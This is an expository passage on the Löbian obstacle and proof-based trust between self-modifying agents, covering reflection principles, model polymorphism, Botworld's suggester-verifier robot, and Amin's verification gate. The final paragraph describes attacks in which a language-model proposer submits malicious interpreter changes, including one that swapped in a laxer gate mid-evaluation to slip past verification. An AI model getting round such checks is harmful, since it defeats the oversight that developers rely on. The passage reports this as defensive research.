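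Fallenstein and Kumar also suggested using their method to build an extensible version of HOL. Milawa accepts a new proof checker only if the old one could have proved all the same theorems. A prover based on their approach could instead require a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true, which would allow checkers that prove more than the old one. For example, a checker that accepted the consistency of HOL as an axiom would fail Milawa's test, because the old checker could not prove that axiom, but it could pass the truth test given the assumption about µ. Fallenstein and Kumar left open how the two approaches would compare in practice.

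The principle does not iterate, which is its most serious limit for a robot that wants to rely on other robots. The observer can assume a strongly inaccessible type and trust the robot's proofs in ordinary HOL. But if the robot makes the same assumption to trust a second robot's proofs, its own proofs are no longer in ordinary HOL, and the observer's theorem does not cover them. The observer can cover them by assuming a second, larger inaccessible type, and would need yet another for a third robot.

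## Trusting a successor that uses the same logic

Suppose the robot on the table wants to replace its program with a better one. The new program would also act only on proofs in F, but it would find them faster and discover plans that the old one could not. Before installing it, the robot has to prove that doing so is safe. Like the observer, it must reason about another agent's proofs, but the only logic it has is F.

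In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. They were studying "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very similar to themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats from one generation to the next.

The robot cannot avoid the problem by working out in advance what its successor will do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that a successor whose every action the robot could predict would be no smarter than the robot. The robot has to rely on general facts, such as that the successor acts only on proofs. They call this Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. Ordinary program verification might show that a military drone obeys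 its rules of engagement, but an AI general running a war would come up with strategies that nobody had listed beforehand. In a 2015 report for MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein argued that the standard model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, ignores this limit on prediction. That was one of their reasons for studying agents that use proofs.

### The argument the robot cannot complete

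*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) states the problem for a "suggester-verifier" agent, which has a fallback policy that gives a default action for every observation. The robot's default action could be to stand still. The agent's untrusted component, the suggester, proposes an action and a proof in F that the action's expected utility is at least as high as that of the fallback action. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, and the fallback action otherwise.

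An engineer who believes that F is sound can conclude that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however bad the suggester is. The robot would like to use the same argument about a successor with the same design:

1. Whatever the successor observes, it either takes its fallback action or takes an action a for which its checker has accepted a proof.
2. If it takes the fallback action, it does exactly as well as its fallback policy.
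3. If it takes an action a because of a proof, then F proves that a is at least as good as the fallback action.
4. Therefore a is at least as good as the fallback action.
5. Therefore the successor does at least as well as its fallback policy, whatever it observes.

Fallenstein and Soares assume that the robot can also prove that its successor's fallback policy is no worse than its own. This, together with line 5, would imply that installing the successor is at least as good as standing still.

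The robot can prove the first three lines by examining the successor's program. Line 4 requires uniform reflection for F, since the robot does not know which observation the successor will make or which action it will choose. By Löb's theorem, F could prove the necessary instance only if it already proved that every possible action was at least as good as the successor's fallback action. The fallback policy would then be the worst of all policies, contrary to the engineer's intention.

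*AI reflection problem*, an early online discussion, considers Wei Dai's suggestion that the robot prove only that its successor's prover has the same theorems as its own. If both use F, the proof is trivial, but the result only supports line 3, which the robot could prove anyway. A similar claim was enough for Milawa because its kernel takes the step to line 4 itself, but the robot has to justify that step in advance, for every proof its successor might find.

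The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that the agent hold the soundness of its logic as a belief outside the logic. The agent could then accept any proof in that logic, whoever found it. A critic replied that if this belief doesn't change what the agent concludes, the agent makes the same decisions as before. If it does, the logic and the belief together amount to a stronger logic, and the agent still has no reason to trust a successor that uses the stronger one. This objection seems correct. The agent with the extra belief is in the same position as the observer who adopted F₁.

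### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares use the example of a button to illustrate an advantage of the robot's failure to complete the argument. An agent wants somebody to press the button but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice at the next step. It reasons: "If I wait, at the next step I will either press the button or have a proof that waiting is just as good. Either way, the button gets pressed eventually, so I may wait." The agent can reason the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button.

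An agent whose logic contained uniform reflection for itself could turn this reasoning into a formal proof. But an agent that uses ZFC and presses the button by default cannot prove that its later self will choose well, so it has no proof in favour of waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. Anyone who removes the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back. Fallenstein and Soares mention that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which used probabilities to get around the obstacle, turned out to have almost the same problem.

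### Descending trust

One way to complete the argument is to give the successor a weaker logic. F₁ is F with uniform reflection for F, F₂ adds uniform reflection for F₁, and so on. If the robot starts with F₁₀₀ and its successor uses F₉₉, the robot has the reflection principle it needs for line 4. The successor can build a third program that uses F₉₈. After a hundred replacements, the latest program uses F and cannot justify another replacement by this method.

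Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed this approach, and Fallenstein and Soares give a version with seven levels above ZFC. They note that every system in the sequence is consistent if a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. The approach's obvious drawback is that the engineer has to fix the number of generations in advance. Each generation also has a weaker logic than the one before, although one would expect a better program to be able to prove more.

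The levels can run out even if the robot never changes its program. In this model, keeping the program is also an action whose value depends on what the robot will do later. A robot that uses F₁₀₀ has no more reason to trust its own future proofs in F₁₀₀ than a stranger's, so it uses up a level whenever it relies on its later decisions.

For some goals, the sequence can run in the other direction. Fallenstein and Soares report that there is an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which proves the next one's reflection principle for Π₁ sentences. "The robot never leaves the table" is such a sentence, so a robot with that kind of goal could justify an unlimited series of replacements. Löb's theorem allows this because none of the systems proves its own reflection principle.

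The method extends to agents that compare total rewards over an infinite future, in which later rewards count for less. The claim that action a is at least as good as the fallback action compares two infinite sums, but it can be written as a Π₁ sentence if the rewards and discounts are computable. It is equivalent to saying that, for any two cut-off times, the reward from a up to the first cut-off, plus the most it could still earn afterwards, is at least the reward from the fallback action up to the second. If a were worse, this inequality would fail for some pair of cut-offs, and a program can check each pair.

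### Model polymorphism

Fallenstein later proposed model polymorphism, a method that lets every generation use the same logic without fixing the number of generations. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented it in HOL4 and explained it with the example of an operating system that can replace itself but has to satisfy some safety property, such as never overwriting a certain file.

A cautious version of this system would accept an update only with a proof that the update is safe until it is replaced. It would also check that the update either kept the same replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, or had none. Verifying this design requires a sound checker and a single reflection principle, which need to be established only once.

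A more flexible system would accept updates with new replacement mechanisms if it had a proof that the whole update was safe. Such a proof has to cover later updates, which the new mechanism will accept based on further proofs. The system therefore needs reflection inside the proof as well as outside it. The previous section's theorem cannot provide this because it does not iterate.

Fallenstein and Kumar define a series of assumptions about the size of a type µ:

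- LCA 0 µ means that µ has at least as many members as the type of individuals.
- LCA (t + 1) µ means that µ is strongly inaccessible and has a smaller subset Q for which LCA t Q holds.

LCA 1 µ is the assumption from the previous section that µ is strongly inaccessible and larger than the type of individuals. LCA 2 µ requires a second strongly inaccessible set inside µ, LCA 3 µ requires a third inside the second, and so on. For any particular t, if inner HOL proves ⌜LCA t µ → φ⌝, then outer HOL proves LCA (t + 1) µ → φ. On its own, this would be another form of descending trust, with inaccessible cardinals as the levels.

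The new idea is to let the safety claim depend on t too. Safe t v now means that system v, and any updated versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Safe 0 v concerns only what v does before its first update. If Safe 0 v holds, then Safe (t + 1) v holds exactly when every version that v would accept satisfies Safe t. Let C(v) be the sentence

for all t, LCA t µ → Safe t v.

The operating system installs v only if its checker accepts a proof of C(v) in inner HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection theorem is:

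For every v, if inner HOL proves ⌜C(v)⌝, then for all t, LCA (t + 1) µ → Safe t v.

The conclusion is slightly weaker than C(v), since it requires one more inaccessible cardinal for each t. To prove the theorem, Fallenstein and Kumar show that LCA (t + 1) µ implies that inner HOL has a model in which LCA t µ is true. If inner HOL proves C(v), then Safe t v is true in this model, and a certificate theorem connects that with Safe t v in outer HOL. The model can differ for each t, which is roughly where the name "model polymorphism" comes from.

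### Two updates, level by level

Let v₀ be the original operating system, v₁ an update that v₀ accepts, and v₂ an update that v₁ accepts. All three require a proof of C(v) before installing any v. The observer has checked v₀'s own behaviour, so she knows Safe 0 v₀. She wants to prove Safe 2 v₀, which covers two updates.

Since v₀ accepts v₁ only with a proof of C(v₁), the reflection theorem with t = 1 shows that LCA 2 µ implies Safe 1 v₁. This holds for any v₁ that v₀ might accept, so assuming LCA 2 µ is enough to conclude Safe 2 v₀.

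The programmer of v₁ must prove C(v₁) in inner HOL. For t = 1, this means proving Safe 1 v₁ from LCA 1 µ. Since v₁ accepts v₂ only with a proof of C(v₂), the programmer can use the same reflection theorem inside inner HOL, with t = 0, to derive Safe 0 v₂ from LCA 1 µ for any v₂ that v₁ might accept. This result and a check of v₁'s own behaviour together establish Safe 1 v₁.

For t = 0, the programmer of v₂ only had to show that v₂ behaves safely before its first update. He could do this by examining its code, without using reflection.

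| Claim | Assumption | Basis of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Safe 2 v₀ | LCA 2 µ | v₀'s code, and reflection on the proof of C(v₁) |
| Safe 1 v₁ | LCA 1 µ | v₁'s code, and reflection on the proof of C(v₂) |
| Safe 0 v₂ | LCA 0 µ | v₂'s code |

Each use of reflection raises the level of LCA by one, but each update leaves the proof one fewer update to cover. The two numbers in each row of the table are therefore always equal. To cover a thousand updates, the observer would assume LCA 1000 µ, and the table would have 1,001 rows.

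Here v₂ uses the same inner HOL as v₁ and requires the same kind of proof from its successors, whereas with descending trust, the program that uses F₉₉ has a weaker logic than its predecessor. Nobody has to choose a number of updates when writing a version, because C(v) covers every t.

The method also avoids the procrastination paradox, because every chain of reliance ends with a claim of the form Safe 0 v, which needs a proof that doesn't appeal to a later version. But this limits the method to goals that divide into claims about finitely many updates. That excludes "the button gets pressed eventually", which sets no limit on how many updates may come first.

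To conclude that v₀ is safe for any number of updates, the observer has to assume LCA t µ for every t. The operating systems never make this assumption. If v₀ accepted proofs that used it, the observer would need a model in which it was true, so she would have to make an even stronger assumption.

Fallenstein and Kumar point out that in ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal, one can construct a model of HOL that satisfies the observer's assumption. A Mahlo cardinal κ is strongly inaccessible and has κ strongly inaccessible cardinals below it. This is more than the observer needs, since it would be enough for µ to be strongly inaccessible with infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals below it. Set theorists often work with Mahlo cardinals, which also appear in research on type theory. Someone who accepts one inaccessible cardinal may still hesitate to accept infinitely many.

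The operating system was only an illustration. An anonymous reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not verified any self-updating program and did not seem to have built the executable checker for inner HOL proofs inside HOL that such a program would need. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed and wrote that the follow-on project had been slow because HOL itself needed further development. That project led to the simulated robots described in the next section.

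### Weaver's assertible sentences

Weaver also keeps one logic for every generation, but he weakens what an agent affirms about its own theorems. He adds a predicate to arithmetic for being assertible. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. His axioms include the following:

- If A, then A is assertible.
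- If A → B and A are both assertible, then B is assertible.
- "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is.
- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when A(n) is assertible for every n.

A further axiom states that the other axioms of the system are assertible. The system can then prove, by induction on the lines of a proof, that all its theorems are assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because no axiom allows one to infer A from "A is assertible", so the system does not prove its consistency outright.

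Weaver adds a rule for action: whenever an agent may act on a proof of A, it may also act on a proof that A is assertible. If the robot proves that an assistant using the same system has proved A₀, it can infer that A₀ is assertible and act on that proof. The rule also handles the two cases that the simple repair described earlier could not. The robot can infer from "A₀ or A₀ is provable" that A₀ is assertible, since this follows in either case. If it has proved that A₀(n) is provable for every n, it can infer that "for every n, A₀(n)" is assertible.

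The main thing Weaver gives up is the step from "A is assertible" to A. He considers it circular because it would endorse all justifications, including those that use the step itself. He also gives up the law of excluded middle for sentences about assertibility, so the system cannot always assume that a sentence either is or is not assertible.

Both restrictions are necessary. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by the first axiom, which contradicts L. The system therefore proves ¬L. If the system could also infer L from "L is assertible", it would conclude from ¬L that L is not assertible, which is L itself, and so contradict itself. With excluded middle, it would prove that a contradiction is assertible.

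The system's endorsement of its own theorems is also weaker than it may sound. All the axioms about assertibility would hold if every sentence were assertible, including 0 = 1. When built on T, the consistent but unsound system of the first section, Weaver's extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. A robot that followed his rule for action could then justify doing anything. Weaver proves that this cannot happen if the original arithmetical system is sound, because then no false sentence of arithmetic is provably assertible. As with the reflection rule, the engineer has to judge that the system is sound.

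So far the assistant only proves theorems, and the robot decides what to do with them. Weaver suggests keeping this division where possible, for example by restricting which parts of its program a machine may rewrite. A successor that acts on its own is much harder to justify, because the first machine has to endorse every decision its successor might make.

For this case he introduces an infinite sequence of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, with the axiom κₙ = κₙ₊₁ + 1 for each n. The first machine may act if it proves that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, where "twice over" means that it is assertible that the goal is assertible. The second machine must prove the same of its own action, with κ₂ in place of κ₁. Whatever the second machine proves is assertible, which adds one layer to the κ₂ layers in its proof, for a total of κ₁. The first machine may therefore activate the second,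 which may activate a third in the same way.

No ordinary natural numbers satisfy all these axioms, because counting down from a natural number always ends. The axioms are still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of them, and a large enough κ₁ satisfies those. Weaver acknowledges that the construction is "nonstandard", and says the same of two earlier ones by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. He suspects that no standard solution exists.

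The construction also seems vulnerable to the procrastination paradox. The first machine must prove that the second will act in some way, but activating a third machine counts as acting. Every machine could therefore be allowed to activate the next without any of them achieving the goal. Model polymorphism seems better for safety properties, because its levels are ordinary numbers and the countdown reaches zero.

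### Are finitely many levels enough?

Another of the Open Philanthropy Project's reviewers thought there were easier ways around the obstacle. Repeatedly adding reflection axioms could let agents produce chains of successors of any finite length. Alternatively, an agent could have a modular structure and improve some of its components, as long as those components kept certain fairly weak properties.

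Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it did not help. He accepted that a finite supply of levels helps "in a sense", but denied that it solves the underlying problem. He wrote that MIRI was studying the obstacle because it hoped to learn why the best existing models of abstract reasoning could not handle self-reference. It was not planning to run agents that reason in arithmetic, nor was it simply unwilling to pick a large number of levels.

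The reviewer's proposal solves the practical problem. A robot that made a thousand decisions a second for a century would make about three trillion, so ten trillion levels would be more than enough even if every decision used one up. The engineer could define all the levels with a short definition instead of writing out each one. She would also need no stronger assumptions than for model polymorphism, which requires LCA t µ for every t to cover any number of updates.

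Soares's reply therefore depends on whether the obstacle reveals something about agents that do not rely on formal proofs. The reviewers doubted this. One expected real agents to reason heuristically and use logic only when useful. Another thought the problem would probably not arise for probabilistic reasoners with the kinds of evidence people have about their own reliability. Soares agreed that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid the problem, and noted that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. But he argued that heuristics probably won't work well if they approximate a method that doesn't work. The procrastination paradox is the best evidence for his view, because the agent's mistake does not depend on how it represents its reasons.

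### Recent work on trust between versions

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected utility and do not need proofs. In the paper's sense, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the opportunity. The agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observations.

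Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If the environment rewards only the agent's behaviour, and not how the agent arrives at it, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes a single choice, which leaves no later decision for it to trust.

Another theorem covers an agent that makes each choice separately. The agent knows that it will use the same decision rule later but not what it will choose, which is the limitation behind Vingean reflection. The theorem makes two strong assumptions: each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent must estimate the value of its future choice at least as highly as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to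 knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They present their proofs as sketches and describe even the results they hope for next as "woefully unrealistic". The theorem replaces the reflection schema with an assumption about the quality of the agent's future decisions that is almost as hard to justify.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) examines systems that change themselves only when a verifier approves. It identifies a failure caused by self-reference that no better measure of performance can remove. It proposes allowing the system only finitely many proposals and limiting the computation spent evaluating them. This remedy is similar to the reviewer's finite supply of levels.

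Current self-modifying systems can also avoid the obstacle by leaving one part of themselves unchanged, as the cautious operating system does with its checker. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own tools and its procedure for finding proofs, but not the copy of Lean that checks them. A problem counts as solved only if this trusted copy accepts the proof, whatever the agent reports. Because Lean checks each proof after the agent finds it, no version has to prove that its successor's proofs will be correct. This works because the agent's task is to produce proofs. A robot whose successor will drive around the table also needs a reason to believe that what the successor proves about its plans is true.

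## Simulated robots that must prove their actions safe

Kumar and Fallenstein set out to build such a robot in a simulated world simple enough to describe completely in HOL. They wanted to find out whether an agent could use model polymorphism, the previous section's method for justifying a series of successors. According to MIRI, Fallenstein thought that people who study only the mathematics of self-modifying agents might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie.

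### Agents inside their own world

Their world was Botworld, a cellular automaton that Soares and Fallenstein had released in 2014. It is a grid of cells that changes step by step according to fixed rules, and the cells can contain robots and items. In the version that *Exploring Botworld* describes, each step has two phases. In the environment phase, the robots' commands take effect. A robot can move to a neighbouring cell, lift or drop items, or build, inspect or destroy another robot. In the computation phase, each robot's program receives a description of what has just happened in the robot's cell and chooses the next command.

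The designers wanted to watch complicated agents play simple games. In one game, a prisoner's dilemma, each of two robots holds an item worth $1 to its own player and $2 to the other player. Each robot has one step to decide whether to carry its item into the other player's cell. The designers were particularly interested in situations that existing theories of agents handle badly, such as an agent whose source code others can read, or one that spreads itself over several machines.

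Most formal models of agents separate the agent from its environment and let them exchange only observations and actions. MIRI calls this assumption "Cartesian", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. An agent that reasons this way cannot model events such as heat corrupting its own memory. In Botworld, a robot's program is part of the grid, and other robots can read it, overwrite it or destroy it along with the robot.

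Suppose, for example, that a robot with a valuable item inspects your robot and joins your side only if yours is running the shortest program that does nothing. If your robot keeps its clever program and chooses to do nothing, it fails the inspection, so it has to replace its program. The simplest theorem by Demski and colleagues in the previous section does not cover this game, because it assumes that the environment rewards only an agent's behaviour.

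Self-modification is an ordinary action in Botworld. In Kumar and Fallenstein's version, a robot's policy takes an observation and returns a command and the policy that the robot will use at the next step. To stay unchanged, a robot returns its current policy as the next one.

A robot inside its world also has to consider that it may not get another turn. Fallenstein and Soares had included this possibility in their earlier model. If an action leaves the robot with policy π, the expected utility of the action is

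P(∗) · U(∗) + the sum, over every observation o, of P(o) · U(o, π(o)).

P(o) is the probability that the robot observes o next, and U(o, π(o)) is the expected utility of responding as π prescribes. The symbol ∗ stands for the case in which the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so the robot no longer simply observes and then acts. Suppose another robot has a 10 per cent chance of destroying ours first (utility 0), and ours has a 90 per cent chance of seeing the charger and driving to it (utility 10). The action's expected utility is then 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

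### What would happen if the robot did something else

The original Botworld was written in Haskell, and its robots used a very basic programming language of their own. For a talk at a 2017 conference on artificial intelligence and theorem proving, Kumar and Fallenstein described a version in HOL. The laws of the world are a function, step, that takes a complete state of the grid and returns the next one. The robots run programs in CakeML, which has a formal semantics in HOL4, so one can prove theorems about what a robot's program will do as well as about the grid.

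However, a robot cannot use step alone to work out what would happen if it chose a different command. A complete state includes the robot's program and so already determines which command the program will choose. Suppose the program will choose "stay". Then "if the robot moves right, it reaches the charger" and "if the robot moves right, it explodes" are both true, but only because their premise is false. A robot that compared its options by proving such conditionals could justify any command it was not going to choose.

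Kumar and Fallenstein avoid this by removing the robot's choice from the state, which leaves a hole that any command can fill. A second function, steph, takes a state with a hole and a proposed action. It returns the robot's next observation and the resulting state, or no result, presumably when the robot does not survive.

If h is the present state with a hole in it, h(π, a) is the state in which the robot has chosen command a and will use policy π next. Let u be the function that gives the utility of how the game goes from there. The robot may replace its default choice (π, a) with a suggestion (π′, a′) if it has a theorem that

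u(h(π′, a′)) ≥ u(h(π, a)).

Both sides of the comparison describe the same world with a different choice filling the hole. Neither side depends on which choice the robot actually makes, so the comparison is still meaningful for the option it rejects.

### The suggester-verifier program, line by line

The robot's four-line program is a version of the suggester-verifier agent from the previous section. Its inputs are a default policy, a suggester σ and the latest observation.

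| Line | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Run the default policy to get (π, a). |
| 2 | Run σ on the observation and (π, a) to get (π′, a′) and a theorem. |
| 3 | Check that the theorem has the required form. |
| 4 | Write (π′, a′) if it does, and (π, a) if it does not. |

Line 1 sets the default, which comes first because the suggester must improve on it. Suppose the robot is on square 3 of a four-square table, and the charger is on square 4. Let the utility be 0 if the robot ever leaves the table. Otherwise, it is 1 plus the number of the next ten steps that end with the robot on the charger. The default is to stay put for all ten steps, which has utility 1.

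The suggester in line 2 can be any program, including one that nobody understands. In this example, it proposes moving one square to the right and then staying there, which has utility 11. It also returns a theorem that the suggestion's utility, 11, is at least the utility of the default.

The suggester in the four-line version returns a finished theorem, while in a slightly different version that Kumar and Fallenstein presented at a conference in Asilomar the same year, it returns a proof that the verifier checks. Returning a theorem makes sense in a prover that follows the LCF design, where only the kernel can create a value of type thm. The suggester can call the kernel any number of times but cannot create a theorem without it, so line 3 only has to check the theorem's statement.

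In line 3, the verifier must check three things about the theorem. Its conclusion must be the inequality above, for this state, this default and this suggestion, because a genuine theorem such as "2 + 2 = 4" is irrelevant to the robot's choice. It must have no unwanted hypotheses, since HOL can prove any sentence from the hypothesis "false". Its context must contain the right definitions and no additional axioms. If the suggester could define u to be 0 everywhere, it could prove that driving off the table was as good as staying on it. Under model polymorphism, the verifier would allow one extra hypothesis, the assumption about the size of µ.

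In line 4, the robot writes one of the two pairs to its memory. If the suggester proposes two moves to the right, which would take the robot over the edge, the inequality is 0 ≥ 1. A sound kernel cannot produce that theorem, so the robot stays where it is.

The check does not protect the robot from a suggester that never finishes. The program would then wait at line 2 and never reach line 4, although it already has a default. A real implementation must either set a time limit or write the default before running the suggester.

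The choice of default also affects how much the suggester has to prove. One seemingly natural default is to stay put for now and run the suggester-verifier program again at the next step. Fallenstein and Soares note that this makes the agent essentially a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself after proving that the rewrite is useful. To show that moving right is at least as good as this default, the suggester must prove a limit on how well the robot could do by waiting, including with all the ideas it might have later. This is very hard to prove, and much harder than showing that moving right is at least as good as staying put for ever.

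Kumar and Fallenstein suggested that a robot could gradually raise the minimum utility it requires of a plan. For example, after adopting a plan with a guaranteed utility of 11, it could require at least 11 from every later plan.

### What the observer learns from the program

Suppose the observer has read the four lines of the program but knows nothing about the suggester. If she sees the robot write a pair other than the default, she can infer that line 3 accepted a theorem. The robot therefore believes, on this report's working definition of belief, that its choice is at least as good as the default. She can learn this without seeing the proof or knowing in advance which pair the robot would choose.

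She needs the uniform reflection theorem for inner HOL, and its assumption about µ, to conclude that the belief is true. The theorem covers every pair the robot might write, as in the earlier coded plans example, so she knows in advance that the robot's choice will be at least as good as the default.

This argument depends on line 3 working as intended, which someone has to prove about the actual CakeML code. The argument also compares the robot's choice only with the default. If the default is to drive off the table, a suggestion to drive off faster may pass the test. Fallenstein and Soares recommend "do nothing" as a default because it is unlikely to destroy the world, but doing nothing is not safe in all circumstances. In Botworld, for example, a robot's neighbours may destroy it if it does nothing.

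The observer learns much less when the robot writes the default. The suggester may have had a better plan but no proof, or a proof with a mistake in its last step. The observer therefore cannot conclude that the robot believes the suggestion is worse, or even that it has any belief about the suggestion.

If π′ is itself a suggester-verifier program, h(π′, a′) depends on what a future suggester chooses, and proving the inequality requires the kind of reasoning that model polymorphism was meant to provide.

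### What the project had finished by 2017

The Future of Life Institute, which funds work on the risks of advanced technology, gave the project a $36,750 grant. In their proposal, Kumar and Fallenstein wrote that the known ways around the Löbian obstacle existed only as pen-and-paper proofs, and that existing software offered too little support for such reasoning. They planned to build a Botworld agent that could replace itself with a provably safe agent of the same design. By 2017 they had reduced the goal to finding out how far theorem provers were from making this possible.

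| Part of the project | State in early 2017 |
|---|---|
| Botworld in HOL | Formalised |
| Suggester-verifier program | Designed |
| Proof that the program is correct | Partly done |
| Library for model polymorphism | In progress |
| Candle, the verified prover the robot would use | In progress |
| Robot that replaces itself with a provably safe successor | Not built |

**Running the suggester**, which is itself a program, was difficult because CakeML had no verified way to run new code while another program was already running. Kumar and Fallenstein therefore spliced the suggester's code into the suggester-verifier program before compiling it. This is awkward for a robot whose suggestions include new policies, since each new policy is also a program. Kumar and Fallenstein would have preferred a built-in "eval" command that runs code given to it as data, but how to give such a command a formal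 semantics and a verified implementation was still a research question.

The size of the proofs was another problem. The inequality contains u and h, so to prove it, a suggester needs Botworld's laws and the utility function written in the robot's own logic. The reflection program's running time then becomes a practical problem, because it grows faster than linearly.

The definitions also have to exist at several levels. The engineers reason in HOL4 about a robot that proves theorems in Candle's logic, and those theorems may concern a successor that proves theorems in another copy of the logic. The sentence "0 = 1" is an ordinary sentence in the successor's logic. In the robot's logic it is a syntax tree, and in HOL4 it is part of a syntax tree that describes the robot's sentence about that tree. Kumar and Fallenstein had begun to automate the translation between levels. The second reflection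 library mentioned earlier uses axioms in place of definitions, so somebody has to establish separately that each axiom is true in the model.

Kumar estimated that building a self-improving Botworld agent would take another four person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had already gone into prerequisites such as CakeML. He thought it looked possible, "but with more effort than anticipated". The grant would have covered only a small part of the four person-years.

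He and Fallenstein were also cautious about how useful proofs could be for AI in general, and called proofs about AI systems premature because nobody yet knew what to specify. The Botworld robot avoids this difficulty because its designers can choose any u they like. He and Fallenstein hoped that the method of reducing a vague requirement to the correctness of a small program would carry over. They compared it to seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, where an argument about the system's architecture reduces security to the correctness of code. For the robot, the requirement "never do worse than the default" reduces to the correctness of four lines and a proof checker.

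### The reviewers' criticisms and later progress

In 2016 a reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project criticized Fallenstein and Kumar's paper for having no case study and no executable proof checker. The reviewer also warned that the approach might fail at scale "in ways that are hard to predict today", and called the project high-risk and high-reward.

Soares accepted these criticisms and added that building practical AI systems out of reflective theorem provers was "in no way the goal". MIRI wanted to test its theory by putting it into code. It also wanted to encourage program verification researchers to develop tools for self-modifying systems, which Soares did not expect them to do otherwise.

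The reflection program was slow, which soon confirmed the reviewer's warning about scale. The criticism about the checker was less serious, because Kumar and colleagues had already verified a theorem-prover kernel in CakeML. The main parts of a checker therefore existed, although Fallenstein and Kumar had not connected them to their reflection principle. That line of work later led to Candle, a complete verified prover.

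CakeML has since gained the missing command too. In *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (2023), Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, including Kumar, added a verified primitive called Eval, which compiles and runs new CakeML code while a program is running. The old and new code can call each other and share values, including functions. To the team's knowledge, this is the first verified run-time environment that can support a standard LCF-style prover. A robot built today could therefore store its suggester as data and run it when needed.

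The criticism about the missing case study still stands. For *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Creighton (2019) interviewed Kumar after he had moved to DeepMind. Kumar recalled that proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection in a HOL prover was a massive undertaking. The team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better idea of what a prototype agent would require, but had not finished one. Nobody appears to have published a finished Botworld agent since.

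### Amin's gate for self-modifying programs

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, which Amin presented at a logic conference in 2026, describes a design much like Kumar and Fallenstein's for programs that modify themselves. It has three components:

- The substrate is the system that changes, such as an interpreter, a program that runs other programs.
- The proposer suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. It may be a person, a search procedure or a language model.
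- The gate is a small, trusted mechanism that checks the evidence and admits or refuses the change.

In the robot's case, the policy is the substrate, the suggester is the proposer, and line 3 is the gate.

Programming languages that could modify their own interpreters date from the 1980s, but they proved very hard to reason about. Even replacing 1 + 1 with 2 may change a program's result if the surrounding program can inspect the text of its parts. Mitchell Wand showed in 1998 that, in one such setting, the only expressions that are always interchangeable are those that differ just in the names of their bound variables. Amin argues that it is time to try again, because proof checkers have become practical and language models can write both the modifications and the proofs.

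In her main example, the admitted change is to the rule an interpreter uses to apply a function to its arguments. The original rule evaluates (+ 1 2) to 3 by applying addition to 1 and 2, but it cannot evaluate (2 3 4), which has a number where the function should be. The proposed rule first checks for a number in that position. If there is one, it multiplies all the numbers together. Otherwise, the original rule applies. With this change, (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, and (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3.

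The gate requires a Lean proof that the new rule is a conservative extension of the old one, which here means that whenever the old rule gives a result, the new rule gives the same result. The proof is possible because the rules differ only when a number is in the function's position, and the old rule never gives a result in that case.

A second proposed change doubles every numerical result. Amin's *lean-emerald*, a small Lean implementation of the design, shows the effect of a gate that admits everything. When the doubling rule is added to the multiplication rule, (2 3 4) evaluates to 48 and (+ 1 2) to 6. The original interpreter gives 3 for (+ 1 2), so no proof of conservative extension exists, and the proper gate refuses the change. Amin also proved that if the interpreter starts as a conservative extension of the original, it remains one after any sequence of admitted changes. Like the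 observer's conclusion about the robot, this result covers changes that nobody has yet proposed.

Amin's gate requires a conservative extension, which must keep every old result, even a bad one. If the robot's old program turned left where turning right was better, her gate would block the correction, whereas Kumar and Fallenstein's would allow it with a proof. Conservative extension also places no restriction on cases the old rule could not handle, so a rule that made (2 3 4) evaluate to 7 would pass. Her criterion is better suited to an interpreter, whose users want their existing programs to keep working, than to a robot that is supposed to improve.

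It is also easier to satisfy. Each proof is about what a specific piece of code does, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise for a single change.

**Attacks through the proposer.** Amin's *lean-green*, a more elaborate version, uses the language model Claude as the proposer. Without a gate, a malicious proposal can replace the rule with one that always returns the same value, so that (+ 1 2) evaluates to 0. With a suitable gate, the interpreter rejects this proposal. A subtler attack switched to a laxer gate while the interpreter was still evaluating the proposal, and then passed that gate. The interpreter now chooses the gate before it evaluates any of the proposal.

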